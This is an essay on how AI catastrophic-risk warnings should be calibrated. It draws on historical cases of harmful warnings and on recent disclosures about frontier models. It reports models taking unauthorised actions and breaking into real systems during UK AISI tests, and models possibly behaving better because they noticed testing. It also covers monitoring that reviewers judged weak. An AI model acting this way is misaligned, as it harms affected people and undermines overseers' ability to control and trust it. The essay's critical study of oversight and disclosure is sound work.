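Governments began to take catastrophic AI risk seriously soon after the warnings of 2023. ChatGPT had also become famous a few months earlier, so the timing alone can't show which of the two caused the change.

The warnings probably mattered a good deal in Britain. The government created a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, a month after the Future of Life Institute's letter, and announced an international summit on AI safety in June, about a week after the one-sentence statement. At the summit, at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up a public institute to test advanced models before and after their release. The warnings probably explain why governments discussed catastrophe in particular, since the popularity of a chatbot could explain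 only a general interest in AI.

Warnings had less influence on the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and was mainly concerned with uses such as hiring and policing. Legislators later added rules for the most capable models, and the warnings may have influenced those rules.

The warnings are most directly connected to legislation in California, where the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have set safety standards for developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A weaker law, SB 53, followed in 2025 and requires these developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 and for a weaker version of the EU's AI Act, although its chief executive,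 Sam Altman, had signed the statement on extinction.

The warnings have also fairly clearly affected safety research. Over the past decade, wealthy donors who accepted the arguments about extinction spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, this spending produced a supply of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Without the warnings, much of their work would probably not have existed so early.

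Political support can also disappear. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Political groups funded by technology companies and investors now use "doomer" as an insult, and Hickok told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Trump administration was pushing back against AI safety. Yet in April 2026 the vice-president and the treasury secretary reportedly questioned the heads of AI companies about the security of their models before the release of Mythos. They may have been more interested in this danger because it was a specific threat to banks rather than a general threat to humanity.

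Nobody can say how many deaths, if any, these measures have averted.

### What moves the public

Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that warnings about extinction have done much to mobilise ordinary people. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news organisations reported on a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

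A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. This method prevents people from rating everything highly, which they often do when they give scores.

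Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so the choice of messages can matter a lot. The result for mental health, for example, depended heavily on one unpopular message.

The test was part of a campaign. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. The researchers believe the danger of extinction is real, and they propose using worries about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce it. They therefore had a reason to look for more popular messages, but no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists with no such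 campaign, also found that people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

However, the method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Nobody checked whether respondents later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Public opinion may also have changed since then. Platformer cites a survey from early 2026 in which AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue.

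An average over 1,063 people would also hide the effect of a message that does little for nearly everyone but changes a few people's lives. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, and that its members are unusual in this respect. Some of them later founded companies, gave away fortunes or drafted laws, and they probably account for more of what the warnings have achieved so far than the general public does.

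## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the cases in which somebody gave a warning, an order or a reassurance. It leaves out the fear of flying after September 2001 because that fear came from the attacks themselves. For Armero and L'Aquila, the column on causal evidence covers deaths caused by the missing warning or the false reassurance.

| Case | Was the hazard real? | Was the evidence good at the time? | Response | How people died | Causal evidence | More response deaths than hazard deaths? |
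|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas road signs | Yes | Yes | Drivers distracted | Crashes | Good for crashes, weak for deaths | No |
| Fukushima | Yes | Good on the danger, poor on doses | Hurried evacuation | Frail people lost care | Strong, though the total is uncertain | Yes |
| Hurricane Rita | Yes | Good for the coast, not for inland suburbs | Millions left at once | Heat, illness, a bus fire | Strong for many of the deaths | Yes, in Texas |
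| Whooping cough vaccine | Almost certainly not | No | Parents refused the vaccine | Whooping cough | Strong, for perhaps 12 to 24 deaths in the first epidemic | Yes |
| HPV vaccine | No evidence of it | No | Vaccination nearly stopped | Cervical cancer, mostly in future | Strong for lost vaccinations, modelled for deaths | Yes, in projections |
| Dengue vaccine | Yes, for a minority | Yes | Distrust of other vaccines | Measles, dengue | Moderate for distrust, weak for deaths | Unknown |
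| Antidepressants | Yes, for suicidal thoughts | Yes, for under-18s | Less treatment | Possibly suicide | Weak | Unknown |
| Arsenic in wells | Yes | Yes | Families changed wells | Diarrhoea in children | Moderate | Unknown |
| Armero | Yes | Good, except on timing | Almost none | Mudflow | Strong | No |
| L'Aquila | Yes | Poor for the reassurance | Some stayed indoors | Collapsed buildings | Disputed | No |
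| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Worry, some action | No deaths shown | None | No |

Deaths from the response exceed deaths from the hazard in four of the 11 rows. Two of the four are vaccine cases in which there was probably no hazard, so a single death from the response was enough for them to count. Fukushima and Texas before Hurricane Rita are the only cases in which the response to a real danger clearly killed more people than the danger did.

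### Three groups of warnings

The alarms about the whooping cough and HPV vaccines were wrong, and some doctors could see this early. *Benefits and risks of immunization against pertussis*, written during Britain's first epidemic, called it doubtful that the whooping cough vaccine caused serious neurological illness.

In a larger group of cases, including the evacuation of care homes near Fukushima, the arsenic campaign and the dengue announcement, the warning was right but nobody had prepared a good response. The danger in Bangladesh was foreseeable. Field and colleagues cite an estimate, made a few years into the campaign, that abandoning a shallow well would raise a household's risk of diarrhoea by 20%. For *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* (2022), Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues interviewed 19 policymakers about the dengue scare in the Philippines. The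 policymakers recalled that health department doctors often could not answer the public's questions, because of legal investigations or because they lacked the information. The antidepressant warning also fits this group, as few patients got the monitoring it called for, but nobody has established that the warning caused deaths.

No case in the table belongs entirely to the third group, warnings that were defensible and look bad only because the hazard did not strike. One part of the Rita case, the order to leave Galveston, does belong there. The city was in Rita's predicted path, and the storm's central pressure was the third lowest on record in the Atlantic at the time, according to the National Weather Service. But the same evacuation also included people who should have stayed at home, and nobody had prepared the roads.

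*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes a purer example, the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. Twelve soldiers in New Jersey caught a flu strain similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and one of them died. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among people who had received the vaccine as among those who had not.

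The campaign was still a reasonable gamble. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans. If vaccination could have prevented a tenth of that many deaths, and the vaccine had killed as many as 60 people, the warning threshold would have been 60 / 3,300, or about 2%. Scientists then believed that a new flu strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, so they had reason to put the probability much higher. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Officials thought that distributing the vaccine at that point would take too long.

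The Texas signs don't fit any of the three groups. The death counts were accurate and the danger was constant, but drivers had no specific response to prepare.

### Five explanations

Exaggeration helps explain the whooping cough scare. The hospital's paper described fewer than 40 children, but a doctor there told a television reporter that he had personally seen about 80 such patients, according to *DTP, DPT vaccine*. Exaggeration also contributed to the Rita evacuation, when officials invoked New Orleans. But Japan's health ministry never called the HPV vaccine dangerous, Sanofi described the risk of its dengue vaccine accurately, and the Bangladeshi wells painted red did contain too much arsenic. More moderate wording would have changed little in these last three cases.

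The lack of a safe alternative explains more. Child deaths did not measurably rise in Bangladesh where deep wells were close by, and one Fukushima care home moved its residents without extra deaths. Hansen and Tickner similarly argue that American regulators' delay in allowing irradiated food did consumers little harm because better hygiene could also protect them from germs.

Both evacuating and staying put can be dangerous for frail people. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi* cites a study of nursing-home residents in four American hurricanes, in which evacuation raised the risk of dying within 90 days by at least 2.5 percentage points. But *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* describes a Florida nursing home that lost its air conditioning after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Twelve residents died, many of them from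 the heat.

This explanation doesn't fit the whooping cough and HPV vaccine scares or the inland Texans. In these cases people had a safe option, either getting vaccinated or staying at home, but came to believe it was dangerous.

Inland Texas is the best example of a warning that reached people who were not at risk. The antidepressant warning also reduced treatment among adults over 30, to whom it did not apply. But Futaba Hospital was less than 5 km from the reactors, so an overly wide audience cannot explain the deaths there. Nor does it explain Bangladesh very well, because the campaign tested individual wells and told each family its own result. The remaining difference in risk was between adults and small children in the same family.

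Most of the harm from the two mistaken vaccine alarms came from late correction. Britain took 18 years to bring vaccination coverage above 90%, and Japan suspended its vaccine recommendation for almost nine years. But faster correction could not have saved the people who died within days, during the Hurricane Rita and Futaba Hospital evacuations.

The people giving the warning often had no control over the response. The FDA could put a boxed warning on a drug's label but could not make doctors see patients every week, and the workers who painted wells red did not decide where to drill deep ones. This lack of control explains the cases better than weak institutions in general. Weak institutions explain part of what happened in the Philippines and Armero, but they are a less likely explanation in Japan, Britain and the United States, which have some of the strongest health and emergency agencies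 in the world.

No single explanation covers every case. The main cause of harm was usually the lack of a safe and easy alternative when the hazard was real, and slow correction of the warning when it was not. This pattern is tentative, because it is easy to find an explanation that seems to fit so few cases.

### Why these cases are famous

Researchers and journalists mostly study warnings that go wrong, because a warning that works leaves no deaths to investigate. *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy* reports that drowning in storm surges was by far the most common cause of hurricane deaths before the 1970s, and attributes the later decline to better warnings and evacuations. When Sandy struck the United States in 2012, about half of those who drowned were in flooded homes in areas under mandatory evacuation orders. The evacuation before Hurricane Rita is notorious, but few people outside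 emergency planning have heard of the evacuations that prevented drownings.

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments act on dangers that turn out not to exist. They collected 88 alleged examples, mostly from critics of regulation. About a third were real risks, and another third were still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, which required government action and high confidence that the suspected risk was absent. They concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

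That conclusion is too strong, because four out of 88 is weak evidence of how often responses kill. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out the alarm about the MMR vaccine, because parents refused the vaccine but no government restricted it. And they put precautions that create new dangers in a separate category, so Fukushima and the arsenic campaign would not count as false alarms either.

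The cases here can show how a warning leads to deaths, but not how often. A fair estimate of the frequency would start from a complete list of warnings, such as every hurricane evacuation order over 20 years, and count the deaths after each. Most warnings probably cause few deaths or none, as the thousands of false tornado alarms suggest. The frequency of missed warnings is also hard to judge from famous cases such as Armero, because people rarely remember the towns that officials rightly decided not to evacuate.

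### How AI differs

Catastrophic AI risk differs from the other hazards in at least five ways that affect whether and how to warn about it.

Tornado forecasters can count their past false alarms, but AI catastrophe has no past frequency, so estimates of its probability rest mostly on arguments, and good arguments can mislead. The 1976 swine flu outbreak fitted three widely held theories about flu epidemics, yet the virus did not return. Smaller AI disasters may eventually provide a partial record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a mid-2026 survey in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public's estimate was 35%. Without a past record, forecasters need a different kind of warning, one that explains their reasoning and what would change it.

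Experts' probabilities also vary widely. In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites individual estimates from effectively zero to 99%. Part of the variation arises because many experts give no time frame and they define "doom" differently, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. The estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard gave an average of about 50% beforehand, compared with 16% among AI researchers, whose median was 5%.

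This disagreement is a reason to change warnings so that they recommend precautions that make sense even at the lower estimates. People who put the probability at 2% and people who put it at 10% can both support a measure that is worthwhile above 1%, but they may never agree on one that is worthwhile only above 5%.

Most people who hear warnings about AI can't take any protective step themselves, whereas a family in Galveston could drive inland. They have no dangerous journey to make and no medicine to stop taking, so the main ways earlier warnings caused deaths don't apply. But warning individuals also loses most of its benefit, as with the Texas signs. This is a reason to alarm the general public less and direct more warnings to people who can change what happens, such as regulators and engineers. The public can still put pressure on governments, but people need to know what to ask for.

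The organization giving the warning may also be building the hazard. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% while continuing to develop AI. Sanofi is the closest parallel, because it warned about its own vaccine. Its warning was valuable because it had the trial data. AI companies also know things about their models that outsiders don't, so silence from them would be worse than a warning. But they also have commercial motives, so their warnings should include evidence that outsiders can check. Unlike a weather forecaster, a company can also reduce the danger itself.

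Finally, the possible loss from AI is far larger, which is a reason to warn more and earlier. Texas improved its evacuation plans after Rita, but nobody would be left to learn from a missed warning of human extinction. Even a much smaller catastrophe would justify considerable precautions. If AI has a 2% chance of killing 800 million people, a measure that removes one-hundredth of that risk saves 160,000 lives on average. It would be worth taking unless it caused more deaths than that, for instance by delaying new medicines.

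However, the same arithmetic can justify too much. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to support almost any action, including violence against the people building AI. The case for an action then depends on whether it would reduce the risk, and there is even less evidence about that than about the probability of a catastrophe.

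## How AI developers and researchers should calibrate public warnings

If AI could kill billions of people, the warning threshold falls almost to zero, but the decision rule still depends on e, the share of the deaths that the response prevents. For a warning about AI, e could be negative, because the response might make a catastrophe more likely. A large possible death toll is therefore not enough to justify a warning based on weak evidence or worded carelessly.

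### The threshold when everyone could die

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and a public warning about it would cause 1,000 response deaths. The estimate of 1,000 is deliberately pessimistic, since nobody has documented any response deaths from AI warnings. The table gives the warning threshold for different values of e, and the average result of warning if the probability of the catastrophe is 5%.

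| Share of deaths the response prevents (e) | Warning threshold | Average lives saved if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 80,000 | 3,999,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 800 | 39,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 8 | −600 |
| 0 | None | −1,000 |
| −0.01% | None | −41,000 |
| −1% | None | −4,001,000 |

The 1,000 response deaths make little difference unless e is tiny. The sign of e matters far more. If e is negative, the warning isn't justified at any probability of catastrophe, and it does more harm the likelier the catastrophe is. When the stakes are high, a warning could do enormous good or enormous harm, depending on the sign of e.

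A warning could raise the risk by persuading another company or government to race for the technology, as earlier warnings apparently persuaded some founders of AI companies. It could also discredit later warnings. Suppose researchers will have much stronger evidence in two years, and a warning then would remove 10% of the risk. An exaggerated warning today removes 1%, but it makes officials more sceptical, so the later warning removes only 8% of what is left. Together they remove about 8.9%, less than the later warning would have removed alone. With p at 5%, the difference is more than 4 million lives on average. Today's warning does more harm than good if it weakens the later one by more than about 9%.

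These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Silence could also have bad effects. But a specific request to someone who can carry it out is much more likely to help than a general alarm. If researchers tell a bank about a flaw in its software, the bank will probably fix it. Some people will press for regulation if researchers tell the public that AI may kill everyone, but others will buy shares in AI companies and most will do nothing.

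### Belief and message

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she expects. For example, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance should occur. Nobody can check this for human extinction, so the best available substitute is to see how well the same person predicts smaller things, such as next year's test results.

A message is well calibrated if its audience, wording, requested action and timing fit the belief behind it. A message based on an accurate belief can still be poorly calibrated. Before the L'Aquila earthquake, the experts concluded that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, but an official told television viewers that the situation was good. The campaign workers in Bangladesh were right about the arsenic, but their advice did not suit families with babies and no clean well nearby.

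The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives a number but no time period, no basis for the number and nothing for the reader to do. The word "could" is also ambiguous. The headline might mean a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is much less alarming than a 10% chance that it kills everyone.

### Likelihood words

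The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a fixed scale of likelihood words. All contributors to its reports must follow the scale, and every report includes it for readers (Budescu, 2016).

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
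| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

Most readers misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested 25 groups of people in 24 countries and found that they took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very unlikely" as too probable and "very likely" as not probable enough. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of people in the study read the terms as the IPCC meant them, and showing them the numbers as well raised this to 40%.

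A table at the back of a report defining its probability words may not help much, because people often ignore such guides, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note. Putting the number in the sentence is safer. Context also changes how people interpret a word. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* cites research in which people took "a slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. A "slight chance" of an AI disaster may likewise mean something different to someone who has just read about a cyberattack than to someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

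Phrases that convey the same probability can also make readers think about different things. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked 481 people in Britain about climate outcomes described as either "unlikely" or having "a small possibility" of happening. Both groups took the phrase to mean a probability of around 20%. But when completing a sentence about the outcome, 97% of those who read "unlikely" gave a reason why it would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Those who read "unlikely" were also about twice as likely to think that the scientist using the phrase disagreed with other scientists (48% compared with 22%).

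In another of the eight experiments, a range of "10–33%" worked much like "a small probability". It drew attention to the possibility that the outcome would occur, and people inferred more agreement among scientists than they did from "unlikely". The wording didn't affect how concerned people were. Without lying, an AI company that wants to reassure people could write "unlikely" and a campaigner could write "a small possibility" about the same estimate. Giving the number makes such slanting harder.

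The IPCC's scale is also too coarse for the worst outcomes. A 0.9% chance of human extinction and a one-in-a-million chance both count as "exceptionally unlikely". With 8 billion people alive, the first means an expected 72 million deaths and the second 8,000.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses words to rate the likelihood of many of its claims. One heading describes hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "very unlikely". Headings for the supporting claims use "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", the latter of which has no equivalent on the IPCC's scale. A reader cannot tell from the headings whether "very unlikely" means 8% or 0.08%, which would call for very different precautions.

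### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five large studies of whether admitting uncertainty reduces people's trust, as many officials and scientists fear. Giving a numerical range around a figure did little harm to trust, and stating the uncertainty in words did slightly more.

Those studies concerned measured facts, but warnings about AI mostly concern the future, and the evidence on forecasts is less encouraging. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* mentions a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. People also interpret ranges in opposite ways. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research on environmental health risks in which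 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Giving a range may reduce trust at first, but a single number that turns out to be wrong could reduce it more later. The frost experiment with students also suggests that people make better decisions when a forecast includes a probability. For AI, a single number would misrepresent what experts know.

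METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, showed how to give a range properly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The main analysis of test scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, and said this was a subjective judgement.

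Anthropic's own statement in August was less informative. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but "about two, and possibly more" would have been just as short and would not have suggested that Anthropic was confident the figure was below two.

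### Findings, forecasts and who should act

A warning about AI often combines a test result, an explanation for it and a prediction about future models. These need different kinds of evidence, so a careful writer keeps them apart. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Newer models behaved better in the same tests, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have noticed they were being tested. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect good behaviour outside tests.

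The warning should then specify who should do what. If a model misbehaves, its developer can restrict it, companies that use it can limit its access to their systems, and regulators can demand tests. These groups should get the warning first and in the most detail.

Privately warning the people who can act on a hazard can become an excuse for telling nobody else. In the Philippines, doctors warned the health secretary about the dengue vaccine, but parents learned of the danger only after their children had been injected. A private warning should come with a date on which it becomes public. Security researchers already do this with software flaws, giving the manufacturer a fixed period to repair them before publishing.

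### Evidence, thresholds and corrections

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists without access could form their own views, and readers could tell whether an evaluator had done a good job or was being friendly to the company.

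Publishing the evidence can also do harm. Anthropic removed from the November assessment most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, full publication would have brought the hazard closer. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. METR could at least tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions. Anthropic's explanation would be easier to believe if it let several evaluators see the withheld evidence and set a date for publishing it once it is no longer useful to competitors.

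A company can also say in advance what evidence would change its warning, so that it can't adjust the standard to suit the result. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, five days after that review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

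Having a threshold gave METR something definite to question. But Anthropic had changed the threshold since its previous risk report, and months passed before outsiders learned that its models might have crossed it. A stricter threshold would specify the measurement, an outside body to take it, and the action that follows. It would also specify what evidence would justify lowering the warning level, because people will eventually stop paying attention to warnings that can only be raised.

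The evidence for correcting warnings promptly comes mainly from the vaccine scares, where most of the harm came from leaving mistaken alarms in place for years. Mistaken reassurances need correcting too. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 test records had found three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan had missed some records, and that staff found a fourth incident in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious and published the correction on 9 September.

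According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its screening programs for eleven months and, after disclosing this, changed an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risks. Companies can't correct errors they haven't noticed, so they also need people whose job is to look for them.

### METR's review of a claim that risk was low

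Anthropic's August report put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was also "low", but they agreed with the conclusion more than with Anthropic's argument for it.

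METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good goals. The reason determines how long the reassurance will last. Supervision that keeps one model safe may also keep a more capable successor safe, but a conclusion that depends on limited capability could become false with the next release.

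Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples, which Anthropic left out of the public version, that made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The public report was therefore more reassuring than it should have been, even though its overall rating was probably correct.

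The check had its own limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments, but readers cannot verify this. An evaluator who knows that a company holds a veto may also write more gently from the start.

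A reviewer can also be too close to the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. These are good reasons to want other evaluators and some legal powers, but weaker reasons to dismiss METR's findings, several of which were unwelcome to Anthropic. In an earlier document, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk.

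A public statement that passes this kind of check should give the reason for its rating, how confident the company is in the methods behind the rating, and when it expires. By 20 October, the models Anthropic had assessed were more than three months old.

### Different duties for different speakers

A developer knows the most about its own models and has the strongest motive to slant what it tells people. It should disclose incidents even when they are embarrassing, state its financial interest and avoid explaining a failure away before anyone has investigated it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that break-ins by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from the letter. The tests'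 faulty connection to the internet does not explain why the models broke in once they were connected.

An outside evaluator's main duty is to tell readers how much it saw, who paid for the work and who could change the text. It can also compare companies, which no developer can do credibly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator that depends on companies for access risks losing it by criticizing them harshly, so governments may eventually have to guarantee access.

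Independent researchers usually have less inside information, so they should make clear what they are inferring from public documents. They are freer to criticise, but they may want attention or funding, and some have believed in the danger for so long that they would find it hard to change their minds. If a model does something alarming in an artificial test, they should say in the headline, as well as in the text, that it happened in an artificial test.

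Government statements have more influence because people often take them as instructions. When Japan's health ministry stopped recommending the HPV vaccine, parents drew conclusions about its safety that the ministry had not stated. A government warning about AI should make clear whether it is information, advice or an order. Governments may also have their own mistakes to report. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on in the tests where Mythos 5 misbehaved. It published a report on the incident in August and a further investigation in October, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

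### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose an AI company publishes the following warning. The company, the warning and all the figures in the new version are invented.

> Our newest AI is showing signs of escaping human control. Humanity must wake up before it is too late.

A calibrated version could read:

> In 9 of 200 security tests in June, our newest model used passwords that we had told it not to touch. Nobody was harmed. We have not seen it do this when customers use it, but our monitoring would miss about half of such cases. We think there is a 0.5% to 3% chance that a model like this one causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2030 by acting against instructions. This estimate is the judgement of twelve of our staff, and we profit from selling the model. Companies that let it run unattended should remove its access to stored passwords by 1 March. We have asked the government's AI institute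 to repeat the tests and will publish its results on 1 May. If the model does this in more than 10% of the institute's tests, we will stop offering unattended use. If it does so in fewer than 1%, we will lower our estimate. People who use the chatbot at home do not need to do anything.

| Vague version | Calibrated version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Signs of escaping human control" | Unauthorised use of passwords in 9 of 200 tests | Readers can judge the behaviour and will not mistake a test for an escape |
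| No evidence about real use | None seen, but monitoring would miss half | Absence of evidence is reassuring only if somebody could have found it |
| No probability | 0.5% to 3%, at least 1,000 deaths, before 2030 | People can disagree with it and later check it |
| No source for the claim | Judgement of 12 staff at a company that profits | Readers know how much weight to give it |
| "Humanity" | Companies that run the model unattended | These companies can reduce the risk |
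| "Wake up" | Remove access to passwords by 1 March | Fear alone gives people nothing to do |
| "Before it is too late" | Results on 1 May, with consequences either way | The company has to raise or lower the alarm in public |
| Nothing for other readers | Home users need do nothing | It discourages the AI equivalent of inland Texans fleeing a storm |

The new version is longer and duller, and fewer people would share it. A newspaper might reduce it to "AI firm admits 3% chance of mass death". The company can't prevent that, but it can put the finding in the first sentence so that people who stop reading there learn something accurate.

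### Objections

Calibration should change the wording of a warning much more often than it delays one. Lawyers may ask for one more review and managers for firmer evidence, until a warning that should have gone out in March appears in December or never. Such delays can be deadly, as at Armero. To prevent them, a company could promise to disclose any serious incident within 30 days, whatever the state of the evidence, and to label the uncertain parts. Anthropic's disclosures in July and September show that this is workable, since it published an incomplete account quickly and corrected it six weeks later.

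Some argue that the public has a right to know about a danger whatever the effect of telling them, and they are mostly right. People bear the risk from AI without having agreed to it, and an official who hides a danger to keep them calm is making a choice that belongs to them. But developers and researchers can respect this right without presenting the most frightening version of the truth, and they can add a probability or a recommended action without withholding anything. The right to know conflicts with preventing harm only when the information itself is dangerous, for example if it would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can then publish the existence and size of the danger and withhold the instructions.

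Numerical estimates are useful even when experts disagree widely, because words can hide the disagreement. Two people can both call an outcome "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other means 30%. Averages can hide disagreement too. If half of a group says 0.1% and the other half says 20%, the average is about 10%, an estimate nobody gave. It would be better to report both estimates and explain why the two halves disagree. When a researcher has no basis for even a rough number, the honest course is to describe what happened, explain why no estimate is possible and recommend precautions that would make sense even if the risk turned out to be small.

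Finally, critics suspect that companies warn about AI to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors or from stricter laws. They have some grounds, since Calvin's list includes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the bill better, but replied that it had taken many safety measures at considerable commercial cost, such as supporting California's SB 53 and delaying the release of Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these measures were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

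A company's motives affect how much checking its warnings need, but not the probability of a catastrophe. Readers can check whether outsiders have confirmed the evidence, and whether the proposed rules would cost the company more than they would cost its smaller rivals. Companies could make this checking easier by publishing their warnings separately from their proposals for legislation. A legislator could then accept the evidence that a model is dangerous and still reject the developer's proposed bill.
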